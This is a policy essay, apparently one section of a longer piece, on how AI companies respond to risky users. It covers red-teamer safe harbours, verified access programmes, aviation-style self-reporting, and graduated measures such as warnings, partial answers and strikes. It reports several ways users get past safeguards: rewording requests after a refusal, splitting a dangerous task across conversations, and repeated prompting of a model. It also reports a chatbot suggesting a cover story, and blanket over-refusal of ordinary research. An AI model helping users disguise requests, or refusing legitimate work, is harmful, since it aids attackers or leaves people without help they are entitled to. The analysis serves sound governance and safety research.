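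### Whether serious offenders would hide anyway

The case for penalties rests partly on the claim that serious offenders hide their purpose whatever the company does. The malware developers' behavior supports this claim, since a refusal was enough to make them change their wording. So does the behavior of one of the Chinese groups, whose staff treated bans as a routine business risk. In work reports they asked ChatGPT to polish, they discussed keeping backup Facebook accounts and separating their activities so that Facebook wouldn't connect them.

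If this is right, penalties mainly change the behaviour of everyone else, such as the half-hearted fraudster who gives up and the person who stopped making pictures for fear of another warning.

In Kireyev's data, a refusal by the model GPT-4o cut follow-up messages by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic, but by only 2.9 points in a sample with many more risky requests. The effect in the riskier sample was still substantial. The figures imply that only about 10% of the refused users there would have continued even after an answer, and the refusal stopped more than a quarter of that 10%. The smaller drop therefore doesn't show that riskier users are harder to put off.

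The argument also doesn't fit well with the scammers who gave their real occupation. They were open about what they did, and if bans and published reports teach people like them to be careful, investigators will have less evidence. We can't tell how common such openness is, because OpenAI can describe only the offenders it has caught, and careless people are easier to catch.

Investigators also use evidence beyond what people type, though. OpenAI began investigating another Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). In an earlier case, somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send fraudulent messages. The developers of malicious software had posted evidence of their work in a criminal group's Telegram channel.

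Scammers have to contact their victims and propagandists have to publish, so both leave evidence outside their conversations with the AI. A company can often find them even if every request looks innocent. Someone who plans a poisoning or a shooting alone may leave very little evidence anywhere else. A ban that teaches a scam centre to word its requests more carefully therefore does limited damage, but a lone attacker who learns to do the same could go completely undetected.

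## Protection for red-teamers who say what they are testing

Honest testing can look like misuse. To find out whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, a red-teamer has to ask, usually many times and in many wordings. If the company closes the account, the tester can't finish the work or check whether the company has fixed the fault. A ban can end a researcher's project, though it may not matter much to someone who jailbreaks models for fun.

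### What testers do when they fear a ban

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar ways around their safeguards. As far as the researchers knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. The researchers withhold most details to protect the people involved. In the one case they describe, the artist Reid Southen, a co-author, helped to show that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without giving a warning or a reason.

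Longpre and colleagues report that fear of suspension leads some testers to delay projects or choose milder subjects. Others share their results only with close contacts, so the company that could fix the fault may never hear of it. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues, who had an interest in looser rules. But the conversations left out anyone who had already given up on such research, so the true effect could be larger.

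Testers leave faults unreported partly out of fear and partly because they don't know where to report them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. Many people post their jailbreaks on social media instead. A promise of immunity would do little for testers who don't know about the reporting channels.

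Some also claim that the threat of a ban drives testers to open-weight models. In the experience of Longpre and colleagues, most of this research used either ChatGPT or Meta's open-weight Llama 2. But researchers also like open-weight models because they can see the internal workings and the developer can't change the model mid-study. ChatGPT's popularity suggests that the threat of a ban did not scare everyone away, perhaps because OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

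Evidence is scarcest for testers who hide behind new or anonymous accounts. Longpre and colleagues mention that repeated suspensions without refunds quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and that bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. This suggests some suspended testers tried to return, but nobody has counted how many.

### Two promises a company can make

A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise people who test or report in good faith under stated conditions. Longpre and colleagues propose two, because a company can punish testers either by suing them or by closing their accounts.

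In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue testers. In the United States it could otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to a computer, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical locks. In return, testers must report faults promptly, avoid harming users, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A tester who broke these rules would lose the protection. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the only judge of good faith, since it could then withdraw its promise from anyone who embarrassed it.

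The technical safe harbour protects testers from having their accounts closed. This probably matters more to most testers than protection from lawsuits, because a company can close an account in seconds, while suing an academic is slow and attracts bad publicity. Account protection is also harder to provide, because the company has to tell testers from attackers.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to protect red-teamers. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and give them access through the institution's keys, which would let an AI company trace any misuse to the institution. Or the company could suspend accounts as usual but let researchers appeal. It would publish the criteria for appeals, ideally have independent reviewers decide them, and restore the accounts of genuine researchers. The appeal process is easier to introduce, but the suspension still interrupts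 the work, and testers have to trust that their appeals will succeed.

OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. But Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Even a perfect safe harbour would not stop testers worrying about their chances of getting a job at the companies they criticise, a concern the speaker raises in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the proposal.

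### Where to send a report

A tester who decides to be open still has to find the right form. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues consulted 49 experts and compared 12 existing reporting systems in 2025 while developing a shared one called FLARE-AI. The 12 were run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. OpenAI's bug bounty form had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously.

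Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so a conscientious tester may have to fill in several of these forms. FLARE-AI lets the tester write one report and choose which developers, security bodies and databases receive it. The tester can also download the report without sending it to anyone. This saves a lot of effort, but only the developers can promise not to ban the person who sends the report.

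Some tests are legally risky to report. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime whatever the purpose, so a tester who shows that an image generator will make them may be confessing to an offence. Only one of the 12 systems had any guidance on this. A company's safe harbour can't help much, because it covers lawsuits by the company and not criminal charges by the state.

### Protection in 2026

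HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that reward people for reporting faults), introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. According to HackerOne (2026), companies that adopt it agree not to sue good-faith testers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms of service, and to support them if somebody else brings a claim. The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls.

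Under the guidance in HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a company should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, and it may not withdraw the protection afterwards. This meets one of the main demands from 2024. HackerOne doesn't explicitly promise that testers will keep their accounts, although the exemptions from the terms might have that effect.

The scheme is voluntary, and adoption could be slow. HackerOne introduced its older safe harbour, for ordinary security research, in 2022. By May 2026, 171 of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account had adopted it, according to pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026). The count doesn't cover the AI version or programmes hidden from that account.

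American law gives AI testers less certainty than it gives other security researchers. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy may not cover all AI research. A test for racist answers, for example, may not involve a security flaw. HackerOne also cites calls to exempt AI research from the copyright law on technical locks.

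AI companies still prefer to choose their own testers. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI vets applicants for its network of red-teamers and commissions work from those it accepts, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic tells outside researchers to do only what they need to prove a vulnerability exists, and to coordinate with the company before publishing. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an Anthropic bounty on jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply for an invitation to take part.

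In the opening calculation, a bounty would reward candour instead of reducing the penalty. A tester who expects payment for a jailbreak has a good reason to report it. But bounties cover only the faults that the company has agreed to reward. Google's programme, for instance, accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines.

### Fewer refusals for people who identify themselves

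People who defend computer systems need to know how attacks work, so their requests to a chatbot can look like an attacker's. OpenAI and Anthropic now let them prove who they are and describe their work in exchange for fewer refusals. This rewards candour more directly than a safe harbour does, because users get better answers as well as some protection from penalties.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue tier for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, and a Red tier that also covers authorised attacks on systems and gives access to specialised models. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for that tier with the US government.

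| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Blue only, on a paid plan | Defense Access only, on a paid plan |
| Organisations | Blue or Red | All three tiers, depending on the plan |
| Checks on individuals | Government ID and a physical security key | Government photo ID and possibly a live selfie |
| Checks on organisations | Review of the organisation, its security work and its intended use | Business registration, plus evidence of testing experience for the higher tiers |
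| Monitoring | Monitors use and limits it to approved purposes | Keeps data and has people review automated flags, with some exemptions |
| Published results | Completion rates by tier and number of approved organisations | Target times for reviewing applications |

OpenAI's Red tier allows far more than its Blue tier or standard access. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal test with requests about advanced attacks, such as getting past a login. The standard model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests, or 2.0% with Blue access. The specialised model available through Red completed 95.0%.

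An individual can therefore hand over a government ID, buy a security key and gain only half a percentage point on these requests. That is little reward for candour, though the test leaves out the everyday defensive work that Blue is meant for. OpenAI says Blue removes filters that can block such work, but doesn't say how much difference this makes.

By September 2026, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). This shows that many professionals will identify themselves if they get something for it, but not whether they had previously disguised their requests or how many impostors gained access. Neither company has published a rate of misuse among approved users.

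Approval also gives users only limited security. Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to drop this kind of clause from their safe harbours.

These programmes are also little help to people who test the AI itself. Anthropic relaxes only its cybersecurity safeguards, and its usage policy still applies in full, so a researcher who wants to know whether Claude can harm a suicidal user gains nothing from approval. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test, so someone approved to test a bank's network still needs permission to test ChatGPT.

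### Access for biologists and the people left out

In biology, both companies deal mainly with institutions. OpenAI's specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, has been available worldwide since September 2026, but only to eligible organisations, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). When the model launched, Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that applicants had to work on improving human health, do legitimate research and maintain strong security controls.

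Anthropic has moved more slowly. Its *Expanding support for scientists* said its Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development questions. The company was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants.

Academics outside well-known institutions may find these programmes hard to enter. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user complains of blanket refusals for ordinary biomedical research and worries that access will favour selected institutions and leave out scientists in countries such as Brazil. This is one person's complaint, but OpenAI's rules make it plausible. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions with service agreements, and OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards create "high friction"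 for some researchers.

Small security firms face a similar barrier. To get Anthropic's Red Team Access without an established accreditation, a firm must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and provide recent evidence of its work. A self-employed tester can't qualify for that tier.

Verification can also go wrong. In the forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company says they passed OpenAI's identity check but still didn't get access, though Anthropic had approved them instantly. The story is unverified, but OpenAI has admitted to a separate fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individuals, apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a verification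 decision. An honest applicant who gives up after such an experience may well go back to making vague requests on an ordinary account.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

American aviation has rewarded people for admitting mistakes since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. The system grew out of a 1974 airline crash, after which investigators found that people in aviation weren't sharing safety information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for most of the system, but the reports go to NASA, which can't fine pilots or suspend their licences.

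Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction, climbs to the wrong altitude and reports it to NASA. NASA protects the pilot's identity and studies the report for hazards that could affect other flights. If the FAA learns of the error from its own records, it can still rule that the pilot broke a regulation, but it will waive the fine or suspension. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* describes confidentiality and this limited immunity as the reporting system's two important protections.

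The immunity covers only inadvertent violations and excludes crimes, accidents and cases that show a pilot isn't competent to fly. A pilot doesn't qualify if the FAA has found them in violation during the previous five years. According to NASA (2021), the pilot must also prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

By September 2017, NASA had received more than 1,485,000 reports through the system and was getting about 7,900 a month. It had sent out more than 6,350 safety alerts, or roughly one for every 230 reports.

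It is less clear how much of this is due to immunity. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says in *NASA ASRS Reports* that pilots often file a report to qualify for the waiver, which suggests that the promise works. But others may report to get a hazard fixed, and there is no version of the system without immunity for comparison. Eisenbraun asked in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) whether immunity was the vital provision.

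The number of reports also can't show whether flying became safer. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* notes that reports are voluntary and give the reporter's own view of events. A rise in reports could mean more mistakes, more flights or more trust in NASA. Aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved since 1976, so we can't tell how much of the fall in accidents is due to the reporting system.

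An AI version could also separate the body that hears the confession from the body that punishes. Testers could report faults to a university or a security centre, which would remove their names before passing the reports on. The time limit would also help, because a tester who waited to see whether the company noticed would risk losing protection.

Immunity that covered only inadvertent violations would protect almost no red-teamers, because jailbreak testing is deliberate. It would suit an ordinary user who stumbles on a dangerous answer and reports it. For deliberate tests, the company could instead grant immunity on the condition that the tester registers the plan in advance and proves afterwards that they reported what they found.

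### If offenders claim to be researchers

Developers' main objection is that criminals will also claim to be testing. This is a serious worry in biology, because making a vaccine can involve growing the germ it protects against. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports Anthropic's view that bad actors use this overlap to present dangerous requests as ordinary research.

Longpre and colleagues reply that safe harbour protection depends on what people do, whatever they call themselves. A fraudster who never reports a fault, or who uses the AI's answer to rob somebody, breaks the conditions and loses the protection. This reply is good for lawsuits, where a court can examine the evidence later, but weaker for account bans, because the company can't take back instructions for a weapon once the user has them.

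A company can reduce this risk by exempting registered testers from penalties but not from refusals. An impostor would then get no extra help from the model, but would get more attempts to jailbreak it. The company would also know who the impostor was and what they were trying to get. This seems acceptable when testing for most faults, but for biological weapons even a few more attempts might be too many.

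Identity checks stop some impostors but also turn away honest people. Suppose 1,000 people apply as testers and 20 are impostors. If the checks stop 15 impostors and reject 300 of the 980 honest applicants, the company loses 20 honest testers for every impostor it keeps out. That loss may be justified when testing a model that can design a pathogen, but it would not be when testing whether a chatbot insults people.

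Identity checks also can't reveal what a genuine expert intends. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases involving biological research that could have helped develop weapons, and said it had banned accounts. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes the people involved as researchers, so some might have had real credentials. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. Both companies therefore continue to monitor people they have approved.

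A more practical objection is that reading the reports takes staff time and money. According to an older article by InvestigateWest, about 10 part-time experts reviewed every aviation report within three days, but they fully processed only 20%, and the system's funding had not risen since 1997. An AI company that promised immunity for every reported jailbreak could receive thousands of reports of the same one. The company could limit duplicates by protecting the account of anyone who reports in good faith but paying only the first person to report each fault.

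## Warnings, partial answers and other graduated responses

Verified access suits people who can prove who they are and what they do. Most people who ask a chatbot a risky question can't or won't do that, so the company has to respond while knowing little about them. A graduated response does less harm when the company misjudges someone, because the first step barely inconveniences an innocent person and the later steps depend on what the person does next.

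### Villages, regulators and courts

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, fisheries or irrigation canals for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom found that these communities tended to use graduated sanctions. A first offence brought a small fine, and the penalty grew for people who kept offending or did serious damage. Ostrom thought a small fine was enough to remind offenders that their neighbours were watching, while a large one could embitter someone who had broken a rule once in an emergency.

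Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave regulators similar advice in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, then warnings and fines, and the loss of a licence at the top. The regulator moves up when a company refuses to cooperate and back down when the company improves. Few cases should reach the top, but persuasion works better when companies know that penalties could follow.

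An AI company's most severe penalty is a ban, which is weaker than a regulator's power to close a chemical plant because a banned user can often return the next day under another name. So it matters more why people obey rules when they are unlikely to be caught. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed residents of Chicago. Those who thought the police and courts acted fairly were more likely to see the law as legitimate and to say they obeyed it, and these views mattered more than the risk of punishment. Tyler relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour, and most of them were presumably not serious criminals. But if the finding also applies to AI users, a fair process could influence some of those whom the threat of a ban doesn't deter.

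### Two experiments on Twitter

Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested a warning without a threat. When software flagged a reply on Twitter (now X) as offensive, a prompt asked the writer to reconsider before posting it. The six-week trial randomly assigned 219,052 users to see the prompts or not. Those who saw them posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies than those who didn't. People responded less as they saw more prompts.

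*A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) notes that users in the trial deleted 9% of the offensive tweets and revised 22%. The other 69% presumably went out unchanged.

Katsaros and colleagues also examined 100 of the edits and found that 37% made the tweet milder and 18% only masked a swear word. At those rates, 100 prompts would produce about eight milder tweets and four masked ones. People may mask a word out of courtesy, as newspapers do, or to get past the software. If the software missed some of the masked words, the true fall in offensive replies was smaller than 6.4%. These users faced no penalty, so the trial can't show whether the threat of one would have led to more masking.

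In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested warnings that threatened suspension. In the summer of 2020, they found 27 accounts that Twitter had just suspended, with 4,327 followers who used hateful terms in at least 3% of their tweets. They randomly divided these followers into seven groups. Six groups each received a different version of a public tweet warning that Twitter had suspended someone they followed and could suspend them too. The seventh group received nothing.

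One warning from a stranger with about 100 followers reduced the share of recipients' tweets that contained hateful terms by 0.7 percentage points over the following week. The average was about 7%, so this was a drop of about a tenth. The researchers found no effect over four weeks.

The two versions that stressed the consequences of losing an account did worst, and neither had an effect clearly different from zero. A version meant to make the sender seem legitimate did best. This fits Tyler's argument, but the differences between versions were small enough that they could be due to chance. Yildirim and colleagues also suggest that the warnings may have worked by making people think about their language, in which case fear played little part.

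The researchers measured hateful language with a fixed list of words, so a user who switched to a coded slur would have appeared to improve. However, people who had learned a code would probably have kept using it, and the fall in hateful language didn't last, so temporary restraint seems a better explanation.

Both experiments concern people who insult others in public, often in anger. They can tone down a message and still make their point. Someone who wants a dangerous fact from a chatbot gains nothing by asking more politely, so a warning may do less to change what the person asks for and more to change how they word it.

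### Explained removals on Reddit

Reddit moderators can leave a comment explaining why they removed a post. Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert studied 32 million posts and found that explanations reduced the odds of later removals, according to their abstract, which is quoted in the forum thread *Transparency in moderation really matters*. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

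Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, describes similar results from about 10,000 Reddit users. After having a post removed, they tended to break fewer rules and get more upvotes, especially if they had received an explanation. The upvotes from other users suggest that the posts improved, but they don't rule out disguise, because Instagram posts with misspelled eating-disorder tags also got more likes than those with the original tags.

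Removal may teach people less than these correlations suggest. In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) tested whether removal itself changed behavior on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. They found that users broke the rules less often immediately after a removal, but found no evidence that it caused other improvements.

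Seeing an explanation of why someone else's post was removed doesn't seem to frighten people. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) compared people who had commented in a thread containing a removal explanation with similar people who hadn't. Those who had commented in such a thread posted more over the next six months, but their posts weren't significantly better. Chatbot warnings are private, so other users hear of them only through complaints on forums, which may leave out the company's reasons.

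The largest study, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), covers 11.8 million removals on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. It estimated how likely each user was to post much less afterwards, keep having posts removed, or do neither, which was counted as compliance. The average probability of compliance was 88% after removals for formatting mistakes and 77% after removals for harmful or illegal content.

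Longer explanations were associated with more repeat violations, particularly after harmful content. Moderators may write more to the worst offenders, so the length isn't necessarily the cause. Messages that gave reasons were associated with fewer repeat violations. A short message with a clear reason seems the safest choice, though this study can't prove it.

For every type of violation, users complied more and withdrew less after messages from bots than after messages from human moderators. Zhou and colleagues think an automated message feels less like a personal judgement. Users withdrew most after a message from a shared moderator account, where they can't tell who is speaking or whether there is any point in replying. An unsigned email from an AI company's safety team may have the same effect.

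None of the Reddit results can distinguish people who reformed from people who learned to hide their violations. Zhou and colleagues count people as compliant if they keep posting and avoid further removals, which would include anyone who learned to get past the moderators. They acknowledge that earlier research left this question open.

### Safe completions

A writer who asks how a poisoner in a novel might escape suspicion could get a safe completion that helps with the plot and the detective's reasoning but gives no usable method. This partial answer would show the writer roughly where the limit is, whereas a flat refusal would leave them guessing whether the objection was to poison, murder or the word "escape".

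A partial answer also reduces the incentive to disguise a request. In the opening calculation, users who face no penalty start to disguise a request when the answer's value to them, V, is greater than 25. If refused users get a safe answer worth S instead of nothing, disguise is worthwhile only when V − S is greater than 25. A nurse with V = 60 who gets 45 of that from the safe part would gain only 15 more from the full answer and can stay candid, but a poisoner with V = 200 who needs exactly the missing part still has a strong incentive to lie.

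A partial answer keeps the account and the conversation open, so the company can see the user's next question. But the model has to judge correctly which part of the answer is dangerous. If it withholds too much, a nurse with a legitimate question still doesn't get the information she needs, and if it withholds too little, someone who openly says they want to poison a person gets the answer without having to hide their intent.

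### Clarifying questions

A chatbot can also ask what the user is trying to do. This makes it easy to be candid, since many people leave out their purpose only because they didn't think to mention it. The answer can also reveal an emergency, such as when someone asks about a fatal dose because a child has just swallowed some tablets.

If an AI gives a dangerous detail to people who say "I'm a nurse" but not to people who say "I'm curious", people will soon claim to be nurses. The company can avoid this by withholding the detail from anyone unverified and using their answer only to decide what other help to offer, so that lying gains them very little. A nurse could get directions to a hospital pharmacist or a poison centre, a novelist help with a scene, and a frightened parent an emergency number.

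The tone of a question about intent also matters. "Why do you want to know?" sounds like the start of an investigation, and some people interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* already felt watched when a chatbot misread an ordinary remark. AI companies have published little about how users react to such questions, so the case for asking them rests mostly on reasoning and doctors' experience.

### Safety summaries

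A safe completion deals with one request at a time, while safety summaries are meant for danger that builds up gradually. These summaries are short notes that carry warning signs from one ChatGPT conversation to another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that a model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. At launch, they covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

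OpenAI tested the notes and related training on simulated high-risk cases spanning several conversations. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. In single long conversations, they improved by 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. A 52% improvement could mean a rise from 25% to 38% or from 60% to 91%, and the second would leave far fewer dangerous answers. OpenAI also wrote the test cases to be difficult, so the gains in everyday use may be smaller.

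In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because errors affect later conversations. A summary could record a novelist's murder plot as a real plan, and for days ChatGPT might respond cautiously to the novelist's harmless questions about medicines without the novelist knowing why.

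Unlike with a ban, users learn almost nothing from a summary at the time. OpenAI also keeps the user and the context, while a new account opened after a ban presumably starts without the old notes. But if people come to believe that ChatGPT remembers every dark remark, some will stop making them. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries, but that doesn't measure whether the summaries make people less open.

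### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a system that switched users to an older, less capable model, Opus 4.8, when it detected possible misuse, according to Techdirt's *Claude stories*. Users still got a response and kept their accounts.

Passing a risky request to an older model makes sense when the danger comes from an ability the older model lacks, such as finding an unknown flaw in software. It adds nothing when the older model can answer just as well. Toxicology textbooks list fatal doses, so for the poison question the protection would have to come from the older model's refusals.

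A false alarm does less harm when it leads to a graduated response than when it leads to a refusal or a ban, but it still does some harm. Techdirt reports concerns about how often Fable 5 switched people to Opus over normal requests. A programmer paying for the stronger model may start to avoid words that seem to trigger the switch, and can learn them quickly because the switch is immediate. An attacker can use the same signal to test different wordings.

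Anthropic also began to require large customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could review safety problems afterwards. Some had previously negotiated agreements that it would keep nothing, and the change put off companies that didn't want their source code stored elsewhere. Monitoring users this way therefore also burdens customers who have legitimate reasons for secrecy.

### Crisis lines and trusted contacts

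When a user is in despair, the useful response is to bring in another person. ChatGPT can show a crisis line number, or OpenAI can connect the user with someone they trust. The user risks nothing by seeing the number and can decide whether to call. A trusted contact can act when the user won't, and is less frightening than a police officer because the user chose that person in advance.

Warnings and partial answers work only if the conversation continues. If a chatbot gives a helpline number and says nothing more, the user may feel politely dismissed. The chatbot can instead offer to help the user decide what to say on the call, and stay available if nobody answers.

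Trusted contacts can still make people less candid. In the survey of American students, telling parents seemed to be almost as strong a deterrent as expulsion, and a teenager whose distress is about a parent has good reason to fear an alert to that parent. An adult may have chosen a partner who later became abusive. Users need to know what would trigger an alert and what the contact would see, and they need an easy way to change the contact. Many of the therapy clients who hid suicidal thoughts wanted the same kind of advance notice about hospitalization.

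### Strikes, notices and appeals

A strike is a recorded violation that counts towards a suspension or ban. It gives people a chance to change before they lose their account, but Gao and colleagues found that a hidden count of strikes can frighten users who have done nothing wrong.

The rules for counting strikes greatly affect a user's chance of losing an account by mistake. Suppose a crime novelist has 100 conversations a year about violence, and the system wrongly records a violation in 2% of them. If one strike closes the account, the novelist has an 87% chance of losing it within a year. If it takes three strikes, the chance is 32%. If the count also resets every three months, the chance drops to about 5%.

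This helps a persistent offender much less. Someone who makes 25 disguised requests in three months, each with a 20% chance of detection, has a 90% chance of reaching three strikes in that time. Strikes that expire can therefore separate the two fairly well, but they do little about a poisoner who asks only once.

A penalty notice should say which rule the user broke, what the penalty is and when it ends. In *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user responds to a report that OpenAI suspended a Japanese manga artist after repeated questions about weapons. The user suggests first telling people that OpenAI can't provide what they asked for and that they should look elsewhere. This is clearer than a sudden suspension, but it also encourages the artist to ask elsewhere, where OpenAI can't see the questions. Offering to help with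 the manga scene in another way would avoid this.

Another participant complains that OpenAI bans businesses that build on its models because of what their customers typed, without warning the businesses first. In this unverified account, the business loses its service and its stored data, and the customer who caused the ban learns nothing from it. If OpenAI sent the business a notice identifying the customer, the business could act on it.

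An appeal lets a user explain a purpose that the first message left out. If a company never believes these explanations, users will stop giving honest ones. Anthropic reversed about a tenth of appealed bans, which shows that appeals can correct mistakes. That figure doesn't show whether the people who lost their appeals thought the process was fair, which is what would matter on Tyler's account.

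### Whether warnings coach offenders

In the same forum thread, one participant argues against any warnings, because they reveal what triggers enforcement. Another points out that spammers and hackers can evade safeguards more easily when they know more about them.

Warner and colleagues heard similar worries in workshops with 18 people, including content moderators, experts on online abuse and people who had sent toxic messages they regretted. They asked the groups to design a phone keyboard that would react to toxic messages as the user typed. Participants expected determined users to try different wordings until the keyboard stopped objecting. They thought ordinary users might also get annoyed and send a voice message instead. They also expected that if the keyboard showed a toxicity score, some people would compete for the highest score.

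These are predictions about an imaginary product, though the masked swear words on Twitter suggest that a little of this does happen. Warner and colleagues also identify the worst design, which lets users test a message before sending it, using the same software that moderates sent messages. They suggest showing users a simple flag with no score, and using a vaguer word than "toxic".

Any refusal reveals that something in the request was wrong, but an AI company can explain the rule without explaining how it detects violations. From "ChatGPT doesn't give doses that could kill someone," the nurse learns what to expect, while a list of forbidden words would do much more to help the poisoner hide. The chatbot also has to avoid suggesting a cover story, as it reportedly did on the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account.

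Repeated attempts after a clear warning are evidence of a user's intent. If someone asks what dose of a drug is fatal, claiming to be a nurse, then a novelist, then a worried parent, the company learns more from the sequence than from any one message. If it had banned the user after the first request, the three requests might have come from three different accounts, and the company might not have connected them.

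### Whether leniency leaves dangerous people with access

A lenient policy lets dangerous people keep their accounts, but the company can still refuse their requests. If a new account takes a minute to open, a ban does little more than a refusal to stop someone who wants one forbidden fact.

The objection is stronger when the conversation itself does the harm, such as when a chatbot encourages someone's violent fantasies. The model then has to stop taking part in the fantasy, and a person has to review the case.

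Fraud is different again, because the individual requests may be harmless. A scam centre may need translations, cheerful emails and staff schedules, which have no dangerous part for a safe completion to remove. Once investigators have good evidence of an organised scam, closing all its accounts is probably the only way to withhold help. The operators may return, but they lose time, and innocent users don't have to guess what is allowed.

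A graduated policy can skip the mildest responses when a request is dangerous enough. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to try persuasion first in most cases, but a credible plan to kill someone calls for a stronger first response than a warning.

### Whether partial answers add up

A patient user may be able to combine several safe partial answers into a complete one. Suppose a dangerous task has ten essential steps, and in each conversation the model independently reveals each step with a probability of 70%. The chance of getting all ten steps in one conversation is under 3%. If the user keeps asking in fresh conversations, the chance of having all ten is 76% after three conversations and 98% after five.

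A model that withholds the same steps every time reveals nothing more when a user keeps asking, so it protects better than one that is only cautious on average. The limits on Fable 5 didn't always stop repeated prompting. Techdirt quotes an account of Amazon researchers using a series of prompts to get information from the model about several security flaws, although Anthropic said the flaws were minor, already known and within reach of other public models.

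Safety summaries could help a model notice when separate questions are part of one plan. OpenAI has said it may extend similar methods to biology and cybersecurity, where people splitting a task into harmless-looking parts is a particular concern. But a user could evade these methods by spreading the parts over several accounts or companies. For knowledge that could lead to mass deaths, refusing to discuss the whole subject with unverified users is safer, even though it will annoy some honest biologists.

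### One question under two policies

The opening example, in which different people ask how much of a common medicine would kill an adult, shows how these measures work together. Under a harsh policy, the chatbot refuses to answer, and the company suspends the account for a week and sends an email threatening a permanent ban and a possible report to the police. Under a graduated policy, the company records no strike. The chatbot doesn't give an amount, but it explains that an overdose needs urgent medical advice even if the person feels well, gives the number of a poison helpline, and asks whether anyone has taken something or whether the question is for work or a story.

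The harsh policy suspends the crime-drama viewer for a week over a moment's curiosity, and the viewer may never again ask a chatbot about medicines, even to check which ones are safe to combine. Under the graduated policy, the viewer only has to read two sentences before going back to the show.

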